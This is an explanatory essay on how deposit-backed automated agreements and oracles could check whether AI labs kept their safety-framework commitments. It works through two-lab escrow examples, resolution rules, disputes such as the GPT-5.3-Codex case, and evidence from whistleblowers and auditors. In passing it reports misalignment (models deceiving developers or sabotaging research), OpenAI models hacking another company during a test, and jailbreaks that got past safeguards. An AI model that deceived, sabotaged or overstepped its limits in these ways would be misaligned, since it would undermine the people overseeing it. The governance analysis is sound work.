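# How automated agreements could verify whether AI labs kept their safety commitments

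## What is an automated agreement, and why does it need someone to report the facts?

An automated agreement is one in which a program carries out the payments or penalties once someone reports that a stated condition holds. The parties write down the condition and hand over the money in advance, so neither can hold the payment back and no court has to order it. Escrow is an older form of this arrangement. A house buyer, for example, leaves the purchase money with a neutral agent, who passes it to the seller when the sale completes. An automated agreement replaces the agent with a program.

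Several writers have suggested using automated agreements to hold AI companies to their safety promises. The companies that develop the most capable models, called labs, have made many such promises, most of them voluntary. Some labs publish a safety framework, a document that lists the safeguards each risk requires. A lab might promise not to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities until it has installed certain protections. If it releases the model anyway, it risks embarrassment and perhaps an inquiry, but faces no fixed penalty. An automated agreement would set the penalty in advance. Someone would then have to tell the program whether the lab kept its promise, and that is the hardest part.

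### From condition to payment

The best-known automated agreements are smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that none can alter it alone. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, traces the term to Nick Szabo, who in 1997 described contracts that hardware or software would enforce in place of the law. On Ethereum, a blockchain built for such programs, a smart contract executes whatever cryptocurrency transactions its code specifies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives a simple example in which one party writes a contract that will transfer an amount to another under certain conditions, then puts it on the blockchain, where the other party can inspect it. A bank could run much the same program on its own computers, but a blockchain is useful when the parties do not want to trust a bank, or anyone else, not to tamper with the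 program.

The agreement needs three things, whatever system it runs on: a condition that is either true or false, a deposit that a party pays in advance and forfeits if it breaks its commitment, and a yes-or-no report from someone the parties have appointed. The report then determines the payment.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a design for machine-checked contracts between AI agents, requires a remedy to have a "decidable trigger" and an available execution routine. A trigger is decidable if some procedure can always determine whether it has been met. The execution routine is the means of imposing the penalty, and a deposit provides it because the money is already there to take. A decidable trigger is harder to provide because the paper limits such remedies to failures that the parties can establish from records, and much of what a lab promises leaves no record that an outsider can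 read.

### The oracle problem

A smart contract can easily apply rules about its own ledger. If an account must pay by noon on Friday or lose its deposit, the ledger already contains everything needed to apply the rule. But a smart contract cannot look up facts about the outside world. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains that this is because every computer in the network has to repeat the calculation and get the same result. If the contract fetched a web page, two computers might fetch it at different moments and receive different answers, and the network could no longer agree on what had happened. A person, committee or automated system, called an oracle, therefore has to write the fact into the ledger first.

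A larger problem would remain even if the two parties removed this technical barrier by running their program on an ordinary internet-connected server instead of a blockchain. The program could download any public page, but it could not find out which safeguards a lab had running on the day it released a model. Those facts are in the lab's private systems and its staff's memories, and the lab stands to lose a lot of money if the wrong ones come out. This is called the oracle problem. A program can enforce a rule exactly, but it cannot check for itself whether the facts reported to it are true, so it acts on a false report just as it would on a true one.

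This weakness has already caused large losses in decentralised finance, the trade in loans and other financial products that run on smart contracts. Kota reports that attackers manipulated oracles 41 times in 2022 alone, causing losses of more than 400 million dollars. An attacker who can feed a contract a false fact doesn't need to find a fault in its code.

### Two labs, 500 million dollars each

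In an invented example, two rival labs, Lab A and Lab B, each deposit 500 million dollars with a program. Each promises that for the next twelve months it will not release a model that its own safety framework rates "High" for cyber risk until certain named safeguards are in place. These might include filters that block requests for help with an attack and stronger protection against theft of the model. By a fixed deadline after the twelve months, an oracle must send the program a compliance claim about each lab, which is a statement of whether the lab did what the commitment required. If the oracle reports that a lab kept its promise, the program returns the deposit, and if it reports a breach, the lab loses the deposit. Whether that loss would deter a lab depends on how much an early release is worth to it.

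For either lab there are four ways this can end. Taking Lab A:

| What Lab A did | What the oracle reports | What the program does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its promise | Kept | Returns the deposit | Nobody, beyond the cost of tying up the money for a year |
| Kept its promise | Broken | Takes the deposit | Lab A, which pays 500 million dollars for nothing |
| Broke its promise | Broken | Takes the deposit | Lab A, and anyone whom the early release harmed |
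| Broke its promise | Kept | Returns the deposit | Lab B, if it held back, and anyone whom the early release harmed |

The second row is a wrongful forfeit, in which a lab that complied loses its deposit. A lab's lawyers would probably ask about this first, because a lab that complies can still lose its deposit if the oracle is wrong. In the fourth row, Lab A releases early and gets its deposit back, while Lab B has given up months of sales to a competitor that cheated. After a few results like that, no lab would bother to comply.

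Lab A would benefit from a false "kept" report and could offer the oracle a large bribe to make one. Lab B might benefit from a false "broken" report, particularly if the agreement gives it the forfeited money. Sending that money to a neutral recipient would remove this incentive, but Lab B could still gain from a competitor losing 500 million dollars.

The labs also have to decide what the program does if the deadline passes and no report arrives. Returning the money by default would let a guilty lab avoid the penalty by delaying the report, while taking the money by default would penalize an innocent lab when the oracle fails to report.

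Even in the third row, where the system works, taking the deposit does not recall the released model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* likewise distinguishes compensating for a failure from showing that the failure cannot occur. A deposit can compensate for a failure and discourage it, but it cannot rule it out.

### Why anyone would want automation

Each lab fears that if it holds back, the others will not. In September 2026 the heads of several rival labs, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said publicly that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time. Competition and the pursuit of profit stood in the way, so their proposals depended on everyone moving together. For steps that would set a lab back and achieve nothing if taken alone, AI Lab Watch,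 a site that tracks labs' promises, recommends that a lab commit on condition that it gets assurance the other frontier labs will do the same, and explain how it could get that assurance. A deposit could provide it. Lab B does not need to trust Lab A's intentions if it can see the 500 million dollars in the ledger and knows that Lab A cannot take it back.

The slowness of courts, usually the second reason given for automating an agreement, is a weaker reason than it looks. Omohundro, who is arguing for a technological replacement, complains that liability lawsuits can take years and that untrained jurors decide them unpredictably. But those lawsuits are brought by people whom a product has harmed, whereas two companies with a contract can agree on a private arbitrator and may well get a decision much sooner. Automation doesn't make it any quicker to find out what happened inside a lab, but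 it does avoid having to collect the money afterwards from a company that doesn't want to pay.

A lab writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it when a promise becomes burdensome. An automated agreement would also help prevent this, because a lab can't change a program it shares with a rival on its own authority. But if the agreement defines "High" as whatever the lab's current framework says, the lab can raise the threshold for "High" and release its model without changing the program. The agreement would have to specify one dated version of the framework.

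### The proposals so far

The running example is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) counted three labs with relatively detailed frameworks of this kind, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and sixteen companies that had announced plans for something similar. Most discussion at that time concerned voluntary commitments by companies. The if-then form doesn't require any particular means of enforcement, and a deposit is one that could be added.

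A year earlier, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had described how several labs might pause work on dangerous models together. Under this scheme, models are tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its lab stops developing and deploying it, and the other labs, once notified, stop work on similar models. The labs then investigate, add precautions, and resume only when they have reached an agreed level of safety. The paper sets out four versions of the scheme, from purely voluntary pausing under public pressure to pausing required by law.

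An intermediate version comes close to the two-lab example. The labs sign a contract with financial penalties, commission a third party to run the tests and take disputes to an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts. Alaga and Schuett doubt that labs would sign. They also note a concern that rivals who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law, though they don't claim expertise in this area and suggest that separate agreements with a third party might avoid the problem. Their other objection is that a lab could pay the fine and carry on. Depositing the money in advance ensures that the fine is paid, but a lab that values an early release at more than 500 million dollars can still choose to lose the deposit.

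A further and more important weakness here is that the labs monitor one another's compliance under the contract version, and it is hard to see how Lab B would know what Lab A was doing. In the version that Alaga and Schuett find most promising, a single auditor with access to every participant's models does the monitoring. That auditor would in effect be an oracle. Alaga and Schuett expect labs to be wary of giving one body so much power, especially where it has to make subjective judgments.

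Some proposals try to prevent breaches rather than report them afterward. In what Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark call a provable contract, anyone who wants to take an action must submit a mathematical proof that it satisfies the rules. A program checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is valid. The proof checker can be short, and Omohundro cites one with 708 lines of code. A hosting service could conceivably refuse to serve a "High" model without a proof that its safeguards were running.

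A proof starts from premises, however, and somebody has to vouch for them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends that before signing, the parties record each remaining premise, who is responsible for it, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. In its example of a payment ledger, one premise is that the payment service enforces its spending limits. For a lab, a premise might be that the filter named in the proof is the one that customers' requests pass through. The proof makes the oracle problem smaller and more precise, which is a real gain, but does not eliminate it.

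*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the commitment into the chips that run AI models. The owner could irrevocably bind the chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, and the chips could show other parties that the commitment exists. Labs could commit on condition that their rivals did too, and renew their commitments some time before they expired, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. This approach suits rules about what the chips compute, but it is less useful for a rule that depends on whether a model deserves a "High" rating, since that is a judgment about test results.

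The same kind of agreement can also pay a lab for good conduct. A donor could place a grant for safety work in escrow, with a program that releases it only when the lab supplies proof of how it has used its computers. The lab then has a strong incentive to produce a favourable report, whereas in the two-lab case the incentive is to suppress an unfavourable one. In both cases, the program pays based on a claim it cannot check.

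### Whether any lab is bound today

As of early December 2026, no AI lab has announced an automated agreement under which it would lose money for breaking a safety commitment. The closest thing to a joint commitment is the accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

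Labs have moved further on giving outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees, and described this as the key step in making any commitment about the pace of development verifiable. Altman said OpenAI would follow. By November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with such evaluators and was proposing legislation to require them. These evaluators could give an oracle a great deal of information, but no agreement currently ties their findings to a payment.

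The evidence on how automated agreements would perform therefore has to come from other fields. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs, are the richest source because they constantly have to settle disputed facts with money at stake. One of them, Polymarket, handled over $33 billion of trading in 2025, by Kota's figures. Blockchain finance adds a record of attacks on oracles. Conventional audits offer long experience of outsiders examining companies that pay them, and there have been some public disputes over whether labs followed their own frameworks. None of these is a perfect comparison. Most prediction markets concern elections, sports and other events that anyone can watch, whereas the safeguards around an unreleased model are visible mainly to the company that built it.

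## Which safety commitments can be turned into a question with a definite answer?

An oracle can report "kept" or "broken" only if the parties have agreed what those words mean. They do this in the resolution rule, which defines what counts as compliance, the deadline, and the evidence that will be used to judge it. Labs did not write their safety frameworks to be judged this way. Several labs have faced public disputes over whether they followed their frameworks. In the best documented dispute, the two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the lab had promised.

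### What the rule has to settle

A usable rule has seven parts. For Lab A's promise in the two-lab example, they might look like this:

| What the rule must settle | Wording that might work for Lab A |
|---|---|
| Who must act | Lab A and every company it controls |
| What it must do or avoid | It must not give outside users the model until the safeguards named in an annex are running |
| What triggers the duty | Lab A or a named outside tester rates the model "High" for cyber risk under one dated version of the framework; a precautionary rating counts |
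| By when | The duty runs for twelve months from signing, and the oracle reports within sixty days of the end |
| On what evidence | Lab A's published safety report, its test records and the logs listed in the annex |
| Who interprets the text | Three people whom both labs chose before signing |
| What happens if evidence is missing | If Lab A withholds or destroys a listed record, the oracle reports a breach |

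Even the word "release" needs a definition. When OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full access through its API, which lets customers run a model automatically and at scale, and kept the riskiest cybersecurity uses for vetted professionals. A lab could argue that a partial launch is not yet a release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, has a definition that would help. A developer "deploys" a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy it or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition doesn't cover use by the lab's own staff, so a promise about internal use needs its own wording.

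The trigger is harder to write, because labs usually rate their own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has said that its original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. A deposit of 500 million dollars would increase the pressure, because if only the lab's own rating counts, the easiest way to protect the money is to rate the model below "High". The table therefore also lets an outside tester trigger the duty.

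A lab normally interprets its own framework as well. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions, with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse them. This is normal for a company policy, but a rival with money at stake would be unlikely to accept it in a contract.

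### From publishing a document to having "adequate" safeguards

A commitment to publish a document is about the easiest kind to check if it includes a deadline. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticises Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. Google had committed to reporting this information publicly. Google published the card later, so the dispute was about timing. The promise, as Ayobami quotes it, has no deadline, so an oracle could not have determined on launch day whether Google had broken it or just not fulfilled it yet. SB 53 now sets a deadline for developers of the most advanced models, who must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it.

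A limit on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is also fairly definite. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the California Legislature specified that the total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Otherwise a lab could stop counting after the first training run and call the rest of the work an "update". Someone still has to obtain the training records, but they can then compare the total with the limit. However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. As Ayobami points out, better algorithms can produce a more capable model from less compute, so a lab could stay under the limit and still build the kind of model that worried the people who set it.

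A promise to run a named test can still be ambiguous, because the result depends on how the lab runs it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes several cybersecurity tests. In one, CVE-Bench, a model tries to break into vulnerable web applications, and OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. In another test, on simulated computer networks, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and on that basis the model passed 80 percent of them. An agreement that only required a lab to "run CVE-Bench" would leave it unclear whether 34 challenges are enough. The agreement would have to specify the version, the settings and the number of attempts.

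A commitment would also have to say which models must take the test. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, writing for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The Information, citing company documents, reported that the release violated the policy and credited AI Lab Watch with noticing. xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The score came from xAI's side, so the only dispute was over which models the limit covered. On Gallagher's account of the framework, xAI's defence looks weak, but an oracle would still have needed someone with the authority to reject it, unless the framework had said that the limit covered "every model,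 whatever its purpose".

Promises of adequate safeguards are the hardest to turn into a question with a definite answer. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that consistently get forbidden material past the safeguards. They found six that worked completely. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. Given 200 tries at each request, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI still concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, because such techniques are difficult to find, account monitoring can catch people who use them, and the company can fix them quickly once they become public. OpenAI may well be right, but a sensible panel could reach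 the opposite conclusion from the same results, and "sufficiently minimize" is too vague to determine which is correct.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The same launch led to an argument over whether OpenAI had skipped a safeguard altogether. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main cyber tests. OpenAI therefore applied the rating as a precaution.

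The OpenAI framework has a table listing each dangerous ability, the risks it could lead to and the safeguards required. For "High" cyber ability, it requires strong security, protections against misuse when the model is deployed externally, and protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means the model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. In the system card, OpenAI described its security and misuse protections at length. On misalignment, it said it was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

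The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, because it did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already given its main defence in a note in the system card, where it said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when "High" cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. But OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

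Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

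California's Attorney General, the only official who can enforce this part of the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Nolan (2026) revisited the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* and mentioned no finding or penalty.

### One set of facts, two answers

Suppose OpenAI had lodged a deposit and the oracle had to answer this question: "Did OpenAI use GPT-5.3-Codex internally on a large scale without the misalignment safeguards required by version 2 of its Preparedness Framework?" Suppose also that everyone accepts OpenAI's account that it treated the model as "High", monitored internal use only after the fact, and saw no long-range autonomy in its proxy tests. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", so assume the internal use qualified.

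On a literal reading, the answer is yes. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI did not have adequate protection, so it loses the deposit.

On OpenAI's reading, the answer is no. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so each one presumably addresses a risk in the column beside it. The only risk there that involves a model escaping OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the model lacks that capability, the risk does not arise, so no safeguard against it is needed and OpenAI gets its money back.

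The literal reading is stronger, because a drafter who wanted the condition to limit the requirement could easily have written it into the requirement. But a careful arbitrator could adopt OpenAI's reading in good faith, and what happened to a 500 million dollar deposit would then depend on which arbitrator the labs had picked.

An appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that a model is safe from misalignment. One is to use tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model cannot act autonomously. So even on the literal reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though that is difficult without a robust test. On OpenAI's reading, the duty begins only once someone shows that the model has the ability, which is just as difficult. The two readings therefore differ mainly over who has to prove what, and the outcome depends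 on what happens if evidence is missing (the last row of the table above).

Adding "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column would have prevented the dispute. But the drafters would have had to foresee the dispute, and OpenAI says it noticed the problem only around the time of the launch.

### Disputes that better wording would not settle

Sometimes the facts themselves are in doubt. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Google said Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done additional ones.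 A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher takes as a sign that Deep Think had been using a new model. Users could not see which model was answering them, and rewording the framework would not have changed that.

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models hacked another company during an internal test, several experts asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. The argument was about both the facts and the framework's wording. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that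 meet a "Critical" standard.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he thought this could be disputed, since "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had used, such as ones that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models as "High", including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It did not name the other, which was unreleased and more capable. To settle this, an oracle would need an agreed meaning for "of all severity levels" and access to a model that only OpenAI could test.

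In the same announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, was "Critical". It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes clear that some training and evaluation continued under the new controls. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt development depends partly on whether a model counts as having reached a level that OpenAI "cannot rule out". A resolution rule should specify this in advance. Counting uncertain ratings as reached makes the rule harder to evade, but it also gives a lab a reason not to disclose its doubts.

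### What California's SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. Because a lab can now be liable for misleading the public, its own account is a somewhat more trustworthy source for an oracle.

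The penalties are small compared with the deposits in the two-lab example. The final law caps them at $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also added an exception for statements a lab made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, this exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance. It would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because the exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements.

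SB 53 doesn't settle what an ambiguous framework means, and it lets each lab choose which document counts as its framework. OpenAI says its framework under the law is a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document is undated, so it doesn't establish which text bound OpenAI in February. It has a cyber risk tier that closely resembles "High", but instead of listing the safeguards for that tier, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

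Gallagher reports that Anthropic made a similar move just before SB 53 took effect, publishing a thinner document to satisfy the law and leaving its more detailed framework as a voluntary policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the thinner document, because its requirements are easy to meet. Two labs writing an automated agreement could make the same mistake by choosing a question that has a clear answer but hardly matters.

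### When a lab changes the text

When a lab makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The change can take effect before the lab publishes it, so outsiders could spend up to a month checking the lab's conduct against a version it has already replaced. Some changes are substantial. In February 2026, according to Gallagher, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Deposits from both labs would address that worry about committing alone.

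An agreement tied to one dated version of a framework also inherits any escape clauses in that version. The OpenAI framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. If Lab A's framework had such a clause, a breach by Lab B could allow Lab A to release its own model with weaker safeguards and keep its deposit. The labs should decide before signing whether they want that.

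A fixed text also becomes outdated. OpenAI revised its cyber tests repeatedly between April 2025 and February 2026, removing tasks that had become too easy and adding harder ones. Old tests are probably good enough for a one-year agreement. A longer agreement would need a procedure for amendments, which might require both labs' consent and apply only to models that neither lab has tested yet.

### Precise rules and broad ones

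Ayobami wants regulators to replace vague phrases such as "significant uplift", which Meta uses in its framework, with lists of specific things a model can do. One example is fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. This would make ratings easier to check and compare. But Ayobami would also count any unlisted task that is equally complex or equally consequential for safety, so someone would have to judge which tasks qualify.

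Leaving out that catch-all would create gaps. SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents", and most of the kinds it lists involve death, injury or other catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that when OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

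Precise rules also give labs a target. After the argument over Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49 percent, just under the company's limit of 50 percent. The model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Broad rules avoid some of these problems but leave more to the lab's discretion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to any particular practice for reducing risk. Broad language may still suit legislation. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers SB 53 stronger for prescribing so little, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Courts and regulators can work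 out what a broad law means over many cases, but an automated agreement may produce only one, and the program pays out as soon as it receives the answer.

The two labs would therefore do better to tie their deposits to a list of named safeguards and published test results than to a promise of "adequate" protection. The drawback is that a lab could install every listed safeguard badly and still get its 500 million dollars back.

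## Who can see what a lab did, and what evidence could they bring?

Suppose the two labs have agreed on a good resolution rule, with a dated framework and a list of named safeguards, and Lab A releases a model in March. Anyone can see the release, but the oracle also has to find out how Lab A rated the model and whether each safeguard was running when the first customer got access. Only Lab A's employees know those things. Machines can supply some of the evidence instead, but most of the available methods prove less than they first appear to.

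### The lab's own account

Lab A has the test results, the launch approvals and the logs of its own safeguards, but it also stands to lose 500 million dollars. If it broke its promise, it might lie outright, but it would be safer to leave something out or to describe a half-finished safeguard as running. It could also be wrong by accident, because the people who write a safety report may not be the ones who switch on the filters.

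A self-report is still useful because it gives everyone else a definite statement to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a verification system that starts with self-reports, called declarations. The system is designed for treaties between states and covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, but most of the reasoning also applies to an agreement between two companies. Each organisation declares what it ran on its chips. Inspectors then check that the declared work followed the rules and that there was no undeclared work.

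The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with an admission in OpenAI's safety report. If OpenAI had had a deposit at stake, its lawyers might have cut the admission. An agreement can make such omissions harder by requiring the lab to answer fixed questions, such as which version of the filter was running at launch and which customers' requests bypassed it.

### What the staff know

Many people work on a large model and could witness what the lab did. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out people such as data centre staff. Fewer people would know if Lab A broke its promise: the team that ran the cyber tests, the engineers responsible for the safeguards, and the managers who approved the launch. That could still be dozens of people, and any of them could tell the oracle.

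Whether any of them would is harder to say. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they reported, and roughly 80 percent of those were mid-level staff or executives. At least 87 percent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, while money was a motive in 27 percent of cases. Many paid heavily for speaking up. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, 43 to 57 percent suffered damage to their careers, and four of the 30 received death threats. (The ranges allow for cases where the public record is unclear.)

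The sample contains only people who spoke up and got results, mostly in famous cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often staff see a breach and say nothing. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is quick enough for a court case but may be too slow for this agreement. If Lab A breaks its promise in the eleventh month, the oracle has only about three months to receive a report. The labs could leave the deposits in place for another year to allow for late reports, at the cost of tying up the money for longer.

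Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some US statutes only let them sue after they suffer retaliation, while others also offer a reward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protections tend to apply only if the person reports on an appropriate topic through the established procedure, and it leaves open whether contractors are protected. Company policies have gaps too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's promise that employees can report noncompliance anonymously inside the company, but the promise it quotes about reports to government agencies covers only "imminent threats to public safety", which might not include a missing filter.

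*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises a similar problem with the US law for government contractors, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger". AI risks are so uncertain that an employee might struggle to prove such a danger. The two labs can avoid this problem by promising in their contract not to punish anyone, including contractors, who tells the oracle whether a listed safeguard was running. An employee could then report that a safeguard was off without having to show that anyone was in danger.

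Inspectors can interview employees without waiting for anyone to volunteer. Baker and colleagues suggest that a lab regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same time, so the lab could not tell from its length who had something to report. Each employee would read the lab's declarations about that employee's work on a computer screen that neither side's representative could see, then tell the inspectors whether the declarations were accurate. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance which questions the inspectors could ask.

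A lab could send impostors or leave out the relevant employees. Inspectors can check names against publications and social media, and someone in the group might reveal the deception. Secrecy within the lab is a harder problem. If only six loyal people know that Lab A launched without the filter, all the other employees will truthfully report that they saw nothing wrong. Staff can also make false accusations, out of spite or for a reward, so inspectors should treat a tip as a reason to investigate further.

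In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) gave whistleblower programmes and interviews their highest feasibility rating and estimated that governments could set up either in less than a year. The rating means no major technical obstacle remains, and it assumes political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two companies that have signed a contract might manage it sooner. The rating does not measure how often such a programme would catch cheating, which Baker and colleagues describe as unclear. They add that there may be fewer human witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering.

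### What outsiders can see

Customers, journalists, watchdog groups and rivals can read what Lab A publishes, note when it launched the model and try the model. On launch day a tester could ask it for help with a cyberattack. If the model helps, the filter was missing or ineffective, but the tester can't tell which from the reply alone. Outsiders also can't be sure which model is answering them, as the dispute over Google's Deep Think showed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a provider can quietly serve a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. The other safeguard in the example, protection against theft of the model, is almost invisible from outside until a thief succeeds.

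Lab B has the most reason to investigate Lab A and also the most reason to accuse it falsely. Its accusations are worth hearing if they include evidence that others can check, such as the exact requests its testers sent and the replies they received. Auditors with access to Lab A's systems could see far more, although Lab A would usually pay them.

### Data feeds and signed web pages

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a reply or a web page, so a smart contract needs some assurance that a copy is genuine before acting on it.

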